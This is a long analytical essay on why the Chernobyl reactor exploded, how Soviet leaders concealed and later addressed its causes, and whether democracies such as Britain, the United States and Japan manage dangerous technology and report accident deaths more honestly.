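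Extra pumps were running by then, and the water entered the core only about 3°C below its boiling point, so a little more heat would turn a lot of it into steam. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, disputed part of this. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International, as he had told the IAEA in 1987, that the high flow had not caused boiling at the bottom of the core. He had an obvious reason to defend himself, since a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison.

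The test went normally for 36 seconds. The commission found no rise in power during that time and no reading that required anyone to act, and it could not establish why the engineer then pressed the shutdown button. Alarms went off three seconds later. The chamber around the core could withstand the steam from two burst channels, but several burst at once. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne lid, which tore open the remaining channels and jammed the control rods about halfway down.

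The rods most likely triggered the accident, though this isn't certain. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, examined 13 explanations, including sabotage and a hydrogen explosion, and found that only the rod effect fitted the recorded data. But three computer models of the rod drop gave peak powers between 3.5 and 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. IAEA advisers thought it hardly mattered which fault came last, because a failed pump or a burst channel could have caused much the same accident.

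### Warnings from other reactors

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed at Unit 1 of the Leningrad station, the first RBMK, and radioactivity escaped. The crew had been running the reactor with a reactivity margin well below 15 rods. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. Privately, the Kurchatov Institute called for an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the effect of steam. In 1976 a ministry commission told the design institute to study the matter, but Chernobyl's Unit 4 still had no such system ten years later.

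In February 1977 the chief designer proposed a partial remedy for the rod problem. An emergency signal would drive upward the short rods that entered the core from below (Unit 4 had 24), putting absorber where the graphite was displacing water. Most RBMK stations, including Chernobyl, never adopted this change. If the date is right, the designers suspected the effect six years before anyone measured it.

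Physicists took the measurements in November and December 1983, while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4 and a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown could add reactivity, and that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". The proposals that followed included redesigning the control rods and, until then, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn. Shteynberg's commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

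In February 1984 the design institute announced that it intended to set such a limit. No more than 150 rods could be fully raised, and the rest would have to stay at least half a metre inside the core. This was a poor rule, because it would have permitted a margin of only three to five rods, but nobody put even this rule into the operating instructions. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

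### What the KGB reported

The KGB had informers at Chernobyl and reported on the station for years. Euromaidan Press (2021) published excerpts from the KGB's files, beginning with a seven-page list of construction faults from late 1978. In February 1979 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, warned the party's Central Committee that defects at Unit 2 could lead to accidents. Pillars in the generator hall stood up to 100 millimetres out of line, according to the KGB's *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (1979).

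The minister of power responded by setting up a commission, led by one of his deputies, that inspected the site, according to a reply published with the memo in *Construction Flaws*. LB.ua (2026) reports that Ukraine's party leader, Volodymyr Shcherbytskyy, also telegraphed the minister to ask for a safety commission after managers ordered foundations laid over damaged waterproofing.

Other KGB reports came closer than those about crooked pillars to the faults that destroyed Unit 4. *From archives of VUChK GPU NKVD KGB*, a collection of declassified Ukrainian files, includes a report on 29 emergency shutdowns at Chernobyl between 1977 and 1981. Staff caused eight and technical faults caused the rest. The report attributed two to unreliable relays and circuits in the control-rod system. According to the report, the design institute and the body that ran the stations had been told about equipment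 problems several times but had not fixed them. By October 1984, KGB officers in Ukraine also had a summary of faults "resulting from design".

The secret police thus gave Soviet leaders a source of bad news that did not depend on the station's managers. This should have reduced the problem Wintrobe describes, in which frightened subordinates tell a ruler what he wants to hear. But an informer on a building site can spot a crooked pillar much more easily than a positive void coefficient. The KGB also had no engineers who could repair a reactor, so its warnings went back to the organisations responsible for the faults.

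### Why the operators did not know

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a cover name for the ministry that built the country's nuclear weapons, was responsible for the RBMK's design, while the Ministry of Power ran Chernobyl. The plant's operators never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident, and IAEA advisers blamed poor communication between the organisations that ran the stations.

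Secrecy is only part of the explanation. The design institute sent its 1984 letter about withdrawn rods to every RBMK station, so someone at Chernobyl presumably received it. But neither the institute nor the station's management told the operators why the limit on withdrawn rods mattered, and the operators understandably went on assuming that the emergency button would stop the reactor in any condition.

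The regulator could have forced the designers to address the faults, but until 1984 it was a division of the ministry that designed the reactor. Soviet rules from 1974 required designers to list every departure from safety standards and get the regulator's permission for each one. The designers of Unit 4 listed none, although Shteynberg's commission later found many. Since there were officially no violations, nobody had to write instructions to compensate for them.

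A Kurchatov Institute specialist traced this attitude to the weapons programme. Soviet military reactors had run for years without accidents, and their designers had concluded that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. At Chernobyl, the reactor relied on operators to follow the 15-rod rule instead of on an automatic shutdown, but the people who wrote the rule had not told the operators what it was for.

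### INSAG-1 and INSAG-7

Some Soviet experts identified the design faults within days of the explosion. On 1 May V.P. Volkov, who headed a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the core's design, not the operators, had caused the explosion. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. The same day in Moscow, Soviet officials told the head of the IAEA that they were willing to share information about the accident.

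Soviet officials left the most important causes out of the account they shared. Experts from the Ministry of Power had blamed the control rods and the void coefficient as well as the staff, but in June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings that attributed the accident only to staff mistakes. He was judging his own institute's work, since it had supervised the reactor's physics. In August a Soviet delegation told a meeting in Vienna that the main cause was "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations.

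The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet delegation's account plausible and did not look for other scenarios. They worked with the Soviet experts on the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The report mentioned the positive void coefficient, which the delegation had admitted, but not the rod effect, which the delegation had withheld. Other authors repeated the claim that the operators were to blame. The abstract of *Accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and its consequences* describes "an almost incredible series of errors".

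By 1992 much of the case against the operators had collapsed:

| Alleged error | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Against the rules | No such rule existed |
| Disconnecting emergency cooling | Against the rules | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval; no effect on the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
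| Running with too few rods inserted | Against the rules | Against the rules, but more dangerous than operators had been told |

The advisers had accepted the 700-megawatt rule on the word of Soviet experts, who told them about it in the week after the Vienna meeting.

INSAG-7 calls the crew's actions "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different condition from the one planned. But it gives much more weight to the reactor's design and to the lack of a safety culture, meaning a commitment to safety throughout an organisation, among designers and regulators as well as operators.

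### Was authoritarian rule the cause?

*Producing Power*, Schmid's history of the Soviet nuclear industry based on interviews and Russian archives, examines the competing explanations. Six Chernobyl employees blamed the reactor's design in their defence, but a court convicted them of criminal negligence. Other observers blamed the way the Soviet Union ran its economy. These explanations overlap but account for different decisions.

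Cost and production targets explain the choice of reactor fairly well. Planners compared three types for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. In 1968 the ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor, but the next year they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get. The government wanted 8 gigawatts of RBMK capacity by 1977. Cost also partly explains the void coefficient, since the designers wanted as much energy as possible from each load of fuel.

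The pressure to keep producing electricity also shaped the emergency system. RBMKs supplied a large share of power in some regions, so their designers rejected the usual practice of shutting the reactor down completely at an alarm. In most emergencies, the system instead lowered the power in a controlled way. Shteynberg's commission added that bonuses and penalties at nuclear stations encouraged staff to put output before safety.

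However, the best explanation for what happened after 1983 is an ordinary organisational failure, not cost. A rule against raising too many rods needed no new equipment, and a letter would have been enough to explain the danger to operators. The designers knew about the fault but had not calculated how bad it could be, and each organisation could assume that another would deal with it. This can happen in a democracy too, as in 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in the United States faced a situation that their reactor's designers had not prepared them for.

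The wish to stay in power does little to explain why the faults were left in place before the explosion. The recorded warnings about the rods went to institutes, ministries and power stations, and nothing in them suggests that party leaders heard of the problem and chose to hide it. Fixing the rods would not have weakened anyone's hold on power. By contrast, the Politburo knew about the biological weapons programme and protected it.

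The concealment in Vienna fits a political motive better, since Volkov had written to the leaders three months earlier. But his letter does not prove that they believed him over Aleksandrov, or that they chose what the delegation would say. A desire to protect the institutes' reputations and keep the other RBMKs running would be enough to explain the concealment.

Authoritarian rule mattered most because it left nobody outside the nuclear industry who could make the industry fix the faults. An independent regulator with the power to close reactors would have constrained the leadership, because it could have stopped stations the leadership had ordered. The Soviet Union had no such regulator, and no law on nuclear power that made anyone fully responsible for a station's safety. Engineers who worried about the control rods could write only to the organisations that had ignored the problem.

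An independent review would have helped mainly if the reviewers could have made the ministries fix what they found, because Soviet physicists had already discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983. IAEA advisers believed that such a review would have revealed the design faults, and there is some evidence for this. In late 1986 Western analysts found that the Soviet figures did not fully account for the surge in power, and suggested that the control rods had contributed to it. Soviet experts first acknowledged this in 1987. The analysts had the advantage, however, of knowing that a reactor had exploded.

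## What did Soviet leaders change after Chernobyl?

In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded after its cooling system failed at Mayak, a plant in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. Historians call this the Kyshtym accident, after a nearby town. Fallout settled along a strip about 300 kilometres long, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth from citizens of Ozyorsk*, a study of people from the plant's closed city. The authorities evacuated the most contaminated villages within ten days but took up to 250 days to evacuate some others.

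Soviet officials did not publicly admit the explosion until 1989. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, had published a book about it ten years earlier, but he had to rely partly on rumours. The explosion was easier to conceal because the site was military and the fallout landed on Soviet territory. Chernobyl was a civilian station, and its fallout reached Sweden within two days.

### The first three days

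The first reports to Moscow on 26 April 1986 were badly wrong. Makukhin (1986), the first deputy energy minister, wrote in *About the accident At Energy Block No 4 of Chernobyl NPS* that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m. and staff were cooling the reactor core. In fact, the explosion had destroyed the core. He also wrote that health officials thought it unnecessary to evacuate Pripyat, where the station's workers lived.

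The KGB's reports that day were no more accurate. They passed on the station's faulty reading of up to 1,000 microroentgens an hour, the most its working instruments could show. The true radiation level at the site was about 10,000 times higher, according to *Political Fallout* (Geist, 2014).

Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of Pravda, later told the Central Committee that the radiation in Pripyat had been evident within an hour, but that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow. Geist found that civil defence officers urged the government to warn and evacuate people, while the party and the KGB worried more about their own legitimacy. Children played outdoors and couples held weddings nearby until buses took people out on 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion.

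On 28 April a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station, according to Reason's *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster* (2026). The Swedes ruled out their own reactors and used the wind and the mix of isotopes to trace where the fallout had come from. Hushtyn (2021) writes in *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* that Swedish diplomats got no answer in Moscow until they threatened to make an official request to the IAEA.

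The Politburo met the same day. According to the nearly verbatim record, the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), Gorbachev asked for a quick public statement and several colleagues agreed. Nobody in the record mentions Sweden, but the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before, and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice it anyway. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, reported that the population was calm but added that only a small circle of people knew about the accident.

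That evening the state news agency, TASS, issued a brief announcement. Swedish pressure may have forced it or only hurried it along. Dobrynin had overrated American intelligence, since the CIA first learned of the accident that day from Sweden, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). If the fallout had not reached Sweden, Soviet leaders might have had much longer to decide what to say.

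### The parade and the speech

By 29 April the leaders knew how serious the accident was. According to Vorotnikov (1986), in *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, Vladimir Dolgikh, the Central Committee secretary for heavy industry, called the situation "catastrophic" and said the reactor was practically destroyed. Gorbachev told colleagues that the more honest they were, the better. He then said they should mention that the reactor had been undergoing planned maintenance, so that nobody would blame Soviet equipment. Ryzhkov proposed separate versions of the news for Soviet citizens, the socialist countries and the West, and Hushtyn reports that the others agreed.

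Radiation in Kyiv began to rise sharply on 30 April, but the May Day parade went ahead the next morning. Valentina Shevchenko, who headed the presidium of Ukraine's parliament, said in 2011 that Moscow had insisted on it. Geist notes that her statements on this contradict each other, so it is still unclear who gave the order. Also on 1 May, the Politburo's Chernobyl group decided to send journalists to report on normal life near the station.

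A week later the party sent its propagandists a circular saying that people were being "promptly and fully informed", with instructions to destroy the circular after reading it.

Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May. In his television address, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)* (Gorbachev, 1986), he said that two people had died in the accident itself and that 299 were in hospital with radiation sickness, of whom seven had since died. The secret figures were not very different. On 12 May the Politburo's group had reported 345 people with symptoms, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (National Security Archive, 2019). But the group's report also counted 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, a figure Gorbachev did not mention.

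On 8 May the Health Ministry raised the permitted radiation dose for the public tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and member of parliament who copied the secret records in 1991, thinks this explains why hospitals soon began discharging many patients. Her explanation is plausible, but most of the patients had no symptoms, and doctors may have finished examining many of them.

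Much of the speech attacked Western governments and media for what Gorbachev called a pile of lies. He pointed out that American officials had taken ten days to inform Congress about Three Mile Island. But he also proposed an international system for reporting nuclear accidents quickly, another for helping countries that had them, and a special conference in Vienna.

### What the Politburo heard in July

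On 3 July Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo that the operators were mainly to blame but that flaws in the reactor had turned their mistakes into a catastrophe. He said that the effect of steam on power was twice what the designers had projected, and that the control rods could make this worse when they first entered the core, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). Soviet leaders therefore knew about the rod effect more than seven weeks before their delegation in Vienna kept it from the IAEA.

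Gorbachev seems to have wanted a fuller account. The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, said foreign experts had already modelled the accident and asked whether the delegation should "present lies to the IAEA". According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), Gorbachev replied later in the meeting that only specifically military matters should stay secret, "especially since they know the factual state of affairs in the West". Anatoly Chernyaev was an aide who admired Gorbachev, so his notes may favour him, but the remark fits what Mayorets had said.

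The public was told much less. TASS reported that the Politburo had blamed "gross breaches" of the rules by the station's workers, according to NZPA-Reuter's *'Gross breaches' caused accident*. That month the KGB also listed the accident's true causes among the facts to keep secret. No available record shows who removed the rod effect from the Vienna presentation. The leaders could have insisted on including it, so they share responsibility for the omission even if the nuclear institutes wrote the text.

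The Vienna meeting was still a departure from Soviet practice. At the end of August, Soviet specialists spent five days there describing the accident to foreign experts and answering questions. In October, Gorbachev told the Politburo with some satisfaction that Chernobyl was no longer an active element of anti-Soviet propaganda.

### Changes to the other reactors

Shcherbina called the remaining RBMKs "potentially dangerous" and presented a list of changes, which engineers extended over the next few years.

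| Feature | Before the accident | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Operating reactivity margin | 26–30 rods, with shutdown required at 15 | 43–48 rods |
| Extra fixed absorbers in a mature core | About one at Unit 4 | 80 or more |
| Reactivity added by losing all cooling water | About 5β | Under 1β |
| Time to insert the control rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
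| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods, inserted in about 2.5 seconds |

With the extra absorbers, a loss of water could no longer cause a runaway power surge by itself. But the absorbers also took up neutrons that the reaction needed, so the fuel had to be more enriched.

One of the first measures, which cost almost nothing, required operators to keep the control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, so that the graphite had already pushed out nearly all the water beneath it. Engineers later redesigned the rods to eliminate the problem.

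The other measures made electricity more expensive, as Shcherbina warned they would. He also proposed that the Soviet Union start no new RBMK stations but finish six reactors already under construction. Only one of those six, at Smolensk, ever ran. The leadership would not close the RBMKs already in operation. Gennady Shasharin, a deputy energy minister, said the oldest reactors at Leningrad, Kursk and Smolensk had to close because nobody could make them safe, and Gorbachev told him this was not serious. Chernobyl's Units 1 and 2 were running again before the end of 1986.

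### Inspectors and treaties

Most of the institutional changes constrained subordinates. The Politburo punished the station's director, several ministry officials and the head of the regulator. A new ministry took over the nuclear power stations. After a shutdown, a reactor could return to full operation only with the chief engineer and a state inspector present, which gave the inspector a chance to object.

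Shcherbina complained that the regulator inspected the nuclear parts of a station and left the pipes and turbines to others. Ryzhkov said its inspectors were often refused entry, and he proposed giving them an absolute right of access. These reforms helped the regulator deal with stubborn ministries, but it still answered to the government and could not have stopped a reactor that the Politburo wanted to run. Shcherbina also had a draft law on nuclear power ready, but the Soviet Union broke up without passing one.

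The nuclear regulator became more independent. In 1991 its commission, led by Shteynberg, blamed the reactor's designers for the accident. The regulator would probably not have done this in 1984.

Two treaties constrained the leadership itself. Both opened for signature in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the accident, and the Soviet Union signed at once. The Convention on Early Notification requires a government to report promptly any accident at a nuclear facility that may send a significant amount of radioactivity into another country. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident and the data other countries need to protect themselves. The Convention on Assistance sets out how governments can ask one another for help.

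Neither treaty has inspectors, and no country has to accept help. In 1986 Soviet officials had turned down a French railway carriage equipped to measure radioactivity in people's bodies because they thought it might contain spying equipment, and the assistance convention would still have allowed them to refuse it.

The notification treaty also wouldn't have required Soviet leaders to report an accident like Kyshtym, since that fallout stayed inside the country. The treaty applies mainly to releases that neighbours would probably detect anyway. Soviet leaders therefore gave up a kind of secrecy that the detection at Forsmark had already shown to be nearly useless, though their promise to supply data quickly had some value for countries downwind.

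### Why the leaders changed course

Soviet leaders disclosed mainly what foreigners could measure. They announced the accident once the radioactive cloud was crossing borders. Hushtyn reports that they agreed to publish data on patients at Moscow's Hospital No. 6 partly because American doctors were working there. General medical and dose data stayed classified for two years, according to a 1989 resolution by parliamentary committees. In August 1986 officials recommended mixing contaminated meat with clean meat at a ratio of one to ten and distributing it around the country. Cassidy (2026) adds in *Chernobyl at 40* that Moscow was exempt. The banned biological weapons programme, which released nothing detectable abroad, stayed secret throughout.

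The damage from the accident explains the changes to the reactors better than detection does. Foreign instruments could not show how many absorbers were in a core at Kursk, and Soviet leaders could have blamed the operators and left the design alone. But by early June Gorbachev put the lost production at 1.8 billion roubles and spending at the site at nearly 2 billion more, and about 116,000 people had left their homes by mid-May. A second accident would have been ruinous, and the country could not easily do without the electricity from the other RBMKs, so it made sense to modify them and keep them running.

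Gorbachev's own aims explain some of the rest. He had been promoting openness, or *glasnost*, since February, before the accident. At the July meeting he used Chernobyl to criticize the ministry that had designed the reactor, saying it had been outside scientific, state and party control for thirty years. He also used the accident to argue for nuclear disarmament, and in his television speech he extended a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests.

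Gorbachev was not committed to openness from the start. In April he wanted to protect the reputation of Soviet equipment, he waited 18 days after the accident to address the public, and in July he told colleagues not to rush to publish anything about their discussion. A leader such as Brezhnev might well have made the same repairs to the reactors, but he would probably have been less willing to send specialists to Vienna or tolerate the criticism that followed.

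### Did Chernobyl bring down the Soviet Union?

Twenty years after Chernobyl, Gorbachev called it a "historic turning point" that had opened the way to much freer expression, until the Soviet system could no longer continue. There is some evidence for this. Savranskaya describes complaints from the clean-up workers, who numbered about 600,000 between 1986 and 1990. In 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov protested to Gorbachev that officials were obstructing a book about the accident. In 1989 clean-up workers in Ukraine tried to set up an independent national organisation.

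Anger about reactors also turned into anger at rule from Moscow. In Lithuania in 1988, the independence movement Sąjūdis led protesters to form a human ring around the RBMK station at Ignalina. In January 1989 Gorbachev complained to the Politburo that all Soviet industry would stop within two years if opposition to nuclear power continued.

But the places with the most fallout did not lead the break-up. Belarus was the worst affected, yet more than 80 percent of its voters chose to preserve the union in a referendum in March 1991, as did about 70 percent in Ukraine. Ukrainians voted overwhelmingly for independence that December, after the failed coup in August had discredited the central government. The Baltic republics, which pushed hardest to leave, had a much older grievance, their annexation by the Soviet Union in 1940. A failing economy and the competitive elections of 1989 and 1990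 would have threatened the party's control even without the accident.

The accident also could not have had much political effect without *glasnost*. Kyshtym had forced thousands of people from their homes but produced no protest movement, because few people knew what had happened and nobody could organise around it. Chernobyl gave people a powerful reason to distrust the government just as Gorbachev was making it safer to criticise it. The accident probably sped up the Soviet collapse, especially in Ukraine and Lithuania, but Gorbachev had an obvious reason to overstate its role, since the alternative was to blame his own decisions.

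## Are democracies safer with dangerous technology?

On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the waste tank exploded at Mayak, staff at Windscale in north-west England discovered a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for atomic bombs. The fire spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. The British government announced the accident and soon banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of countryside, while Soviet officials admitted nothing about Mayak for 32 years.

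Britain was less open about the causes. An inquiry led by the physicist William Penney found weaknesses in the reactor's instruments and in the organisation that ran it. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld Penney's report and published a shorter account that emphasised misjudgments by the staff. He wanted the United States to share nuclear weapons secrets again and feared that the full report would discourage the Americans. The full report came out in 1988. Soviet officials did something similar at the Vienna meeting in 1986, when they blamed the Chernobyl operators and left out the role of the control rods.

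In December 1949 the United States deliberately released radioactivity from Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington State. Workers dissolved reactor fuel that had cooled for much less time than usual, and about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 drifted over farms and towns. The Three Mile Island accident released fewer than 20. The military wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Nobody warned the residents, who learned of the release in 1986, after local campaigners and journalists pressed the government for Hanford's records.

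Britain and the United States kept embarrassing facts about their weapons plants secret for 30 and 36 years, respectively, about as long as the Soviet Union did. People near Windscale were still better off than people near Hanford because Britain banned the sale of local milk. Such a ban protects children from radioactive iodine even if the government lies about the cause of the accident.

### Bombers and coded locks

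In the 1960s the United States kept several B-52 bombers in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The Soviet Union left its bombers unloaded in peacetime. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, a village in southern Spain, and its four bombs fell. The conventional explosive in two of them went off on the ground and scattered plutonium. A third landed in the sea, and American officials took about six weeks to admit publicly that it was missing.

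Two years later a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, and the explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. Greenland belonged to Denmark, whose governments had told voters that they allowed no nuclear weapons on Danish soil. But Prime Minister H. C. Hansen had privately let the Americans know in 1957 that he would not object to them, and the public found out only in 1995. The United States had cut the number of these flights after Palomares, but ended them only after the crash at Thule.

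The American armed forces were also slow to accept locks on their weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter by the computer security researcher Ross Anderson, describes how an inspection party at a German airfield found a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons, where the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. Officials told Congress that the aim was to keep the weapons from foreigners, but Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, worried more about American officers.

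About twenty years after engineers began developing permissive action links, roughly half the American warheads in Europe still had older four-digit locks. Blair, the former launch officer who rated the Soviet safeguards highly, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, resisted the new policy. By his account, it kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 and lied about this to successive presidents and defence secretaries. Others say the zeros applied to only one of the codes involved. The US Defense Department's manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) listed coded inputs as a requirement for launching any intercontinental missile.

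If Blair is right, American generals defied their elected superiors on nuclear safety for more than a decade. They had a motive that their Soviet counterparts lacked, because coded locks shifted power from Strategic Air Command to civilians, whereas the Soviet General Staff held the codes itself.

Britain places great trust in its submarine officers. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the officers of a British missile submarine keep the arming material in safes on board, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use it. They can fire if they agree among themselves. A government that does not fear a coup can accept this arrangement, which guarantees retaliation even if London is destroyed. In the United States, no one may approach a nuclear weapon alone, and similar dual control applies at every level below the president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent.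 On paper, Soviet rules constrained both the crews and the leader more tightly than British or American rules did.

Requiring several people to check something also helps less than it seems to. If five people check independently and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing a mistake, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. In 2007 the crew of an American bomber flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana while everyone took them for dummies. Procedures required five checks, but each person relied on the others or skipped a step, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours. The press reported the story within about a week, and the following year the defence secretary dismissed the air force's civilian head and its top general.

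### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and cut off its electricity. Three reactor cores melted. TEPCO, the company that ran the station, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far higher than the station could withstand. It asked for more studies but built no new defences. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the Soviet regulator had belonged to the ministry that designed the RBMK. TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, and in 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use it.

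The Japanese and Soviet responses were less alike. Japan's parliament appointed its own commission, which could demand documents. In 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company, the regulator and the government. A more independent regulator took over that September, and for nearly two years from 2013 no reactor in Japan ran. Gorbachev, by contrast, dismissed a deputy minister's plea to close even the oldest RBMK reactors.

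Japan therefore accepted a constraint on its government that Soviet leaders did not. But it already had a free press and a competitively elected parliament before 2011, and neither had made TEPCO build a higher seawall. Outside scrutiny seems to have done much more to correct the fault after the accident than to find it beforehand.

### How Nixon gave up germ weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. No treaty required it, and he had no assurance that the Soviet Union would do the same. His advisers thought that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might copy them.

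Most senior Soviet officers also thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, yet two years later the Central Committee approved a huge expansion. The best explanation for the difference is who could take part in the argument. Americans knew their country had a germ weapons programme. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and the press and Congress began asking about chemical and biological weapons generally. Scientists such as Meselson could lobby openly against the programme. In Moscow only people with clearance could lobby, and they included Ovchinnikov and Smirnov, who wanted the money.

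Despite Nixon's order to destroy US toxin weapons, the CIA kept a small amount of shellfish toxin, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. No comparable body could investigate the Soviet Central Committee, and the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention until it collapsed.

### How governments count the dead

In August 1975 a typhoon stalled over Henan province in central China, and the Banqiao dam collapsed along with dozens of others. The hydrologist Chen Xing had wanted more sluice gates on dams in the area, but officials had overruled him. The official count of people who drowned is now about 26,000, while estimates that include later deaths from disease and hunger run from 171,000 to 230,000. The government kept the death toll secret for years, so a researcher comparing dam safety across countries in 1980 would have missed what was probably the deadliest dam failure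 in history.

Under-reporting can completely reverse a comparison between countries. Suppose two governments each publish a total of 90 accidents for the year. The first reports nine accidents in ten and the second reports three in ten. To recover the true number, divide the published total by the share reported:

- first country: 90 / 0.9 = 100 accidents
- second country: 90 / 0.3 = 300 accidents

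If one government reports nine in ten accidents and another reports three in ten, equal published totals mean that the second country has had three times as many accidents. If both countries had 300 accidents, the first would publish 270 and the second 90, so the more honest government would look three times worse. If the second government then began reporting six in ten, its published total would double even though the country had become no less safe.

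China has given its officials a direct incentive to under-report accidental deaths. A programme that began in 2004 set each province yearly limits, called "death ceilings", for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding one hurt officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) compared reported deaths with the ceilings and found that, in every category, many totals were just below the ceiling and few were just above it.

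Better safety alone should lower the totals without producing such a break, because nobody can control accidents precisely enough to keep deaths just under the ceiling. Officials could have produced the same pattern honestly by closing dangerous mines late in the year when deaths neared the ceiling, so the evidence of manipulation is strong but not conclusive. The ceilings may also have saved lives. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, but more officials in those provinces had a reason to hide deaths.

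Central government rules are also harder to enforce against people with powerful friends. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones. Companies with a former top official among their executives had few if any safety inspections. After a fatal accident, connected companies' share prices fell and their well-connected executives tended to leave, so the connections apparently did more to help companies avoid precautions than to help them escape blame.

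The Covid-19 pandemic made it possible to estimate under-reporting in many countries at once. *Blessing or Curse of Democracy?* (2021) divided each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal period, by its official Covid-19 deaths. A high ratio suggests that the official count missed many deaths. Less democratic countries tended to have higher ratios, with correlations of −0.62 and −0.51 between the ratio and two democracy indices, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

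These governments may not all have been lying. *Political Regime and COVID 19 death rate* (2021) attributes under-reporting mainly to characteristics that tend to go with a country's type of government, rather than to the type of government itself. A country without enough doctors to certify deaths will undercount them whatever its rulers want. The paper accepts that over decades the type of government may itself determine how good the health and statistical services are. Either way, published totals are likely to make authoritarian countries look safer than they are.

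### What is left after income

Rich countries are more often democratic, and they can also afford stronger buildings and better hospitals. If a comparison ignores income, some of the safety that comes from wealth will therefore look like an effect of democracy.

The economist Matthew Kahn (2005) studied deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found fewer in democracies. Rich countries also had far fewer deaths than poor ones, despite having about as many disasters. Kahn estimated that if income per person in a country of 100 million people rose from $2,000 to $14,000, the country would have about 760 fewer disaster deaths a year.

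Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025) tried harder to separate the two influences in *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, a newer study of 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018. They controlled for each flood's severity, the number of people exposed, national income and local living standards. Floods still killed fewer people where governments were accountable to voters and a free press. The difference was small for a typical flood and larger for the worst ones.

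Vesco and colleagues predicted deaths in the floods of 2015–2018 twice, first with each country's real political conditions and then with New Zealand's. The average prediction fell from 93 deaths per flood to 48. But New Zealand is peaceful and has a competent civil service as well as being democratic, and recent armed conflict was the best political predictor of deaths. When they changed one political feature at a time, predicted deaths fell by 4 to 48 percent, depending on the feature. The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to China, which is at peace and has a capable administration. In this model, China differs from New Zealand mainly in accountability, whose effect is smaller and harder to distinguish from that of good administration. *Gimme Shelter* likewise concludes that democratic institutions alone do not protect people from disasters.

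Vesco and colleagues acknowledge that deaths in closed societies are harder to verify. If governments there underreport deaths, the real advantage of democracies is larger than the estimate.

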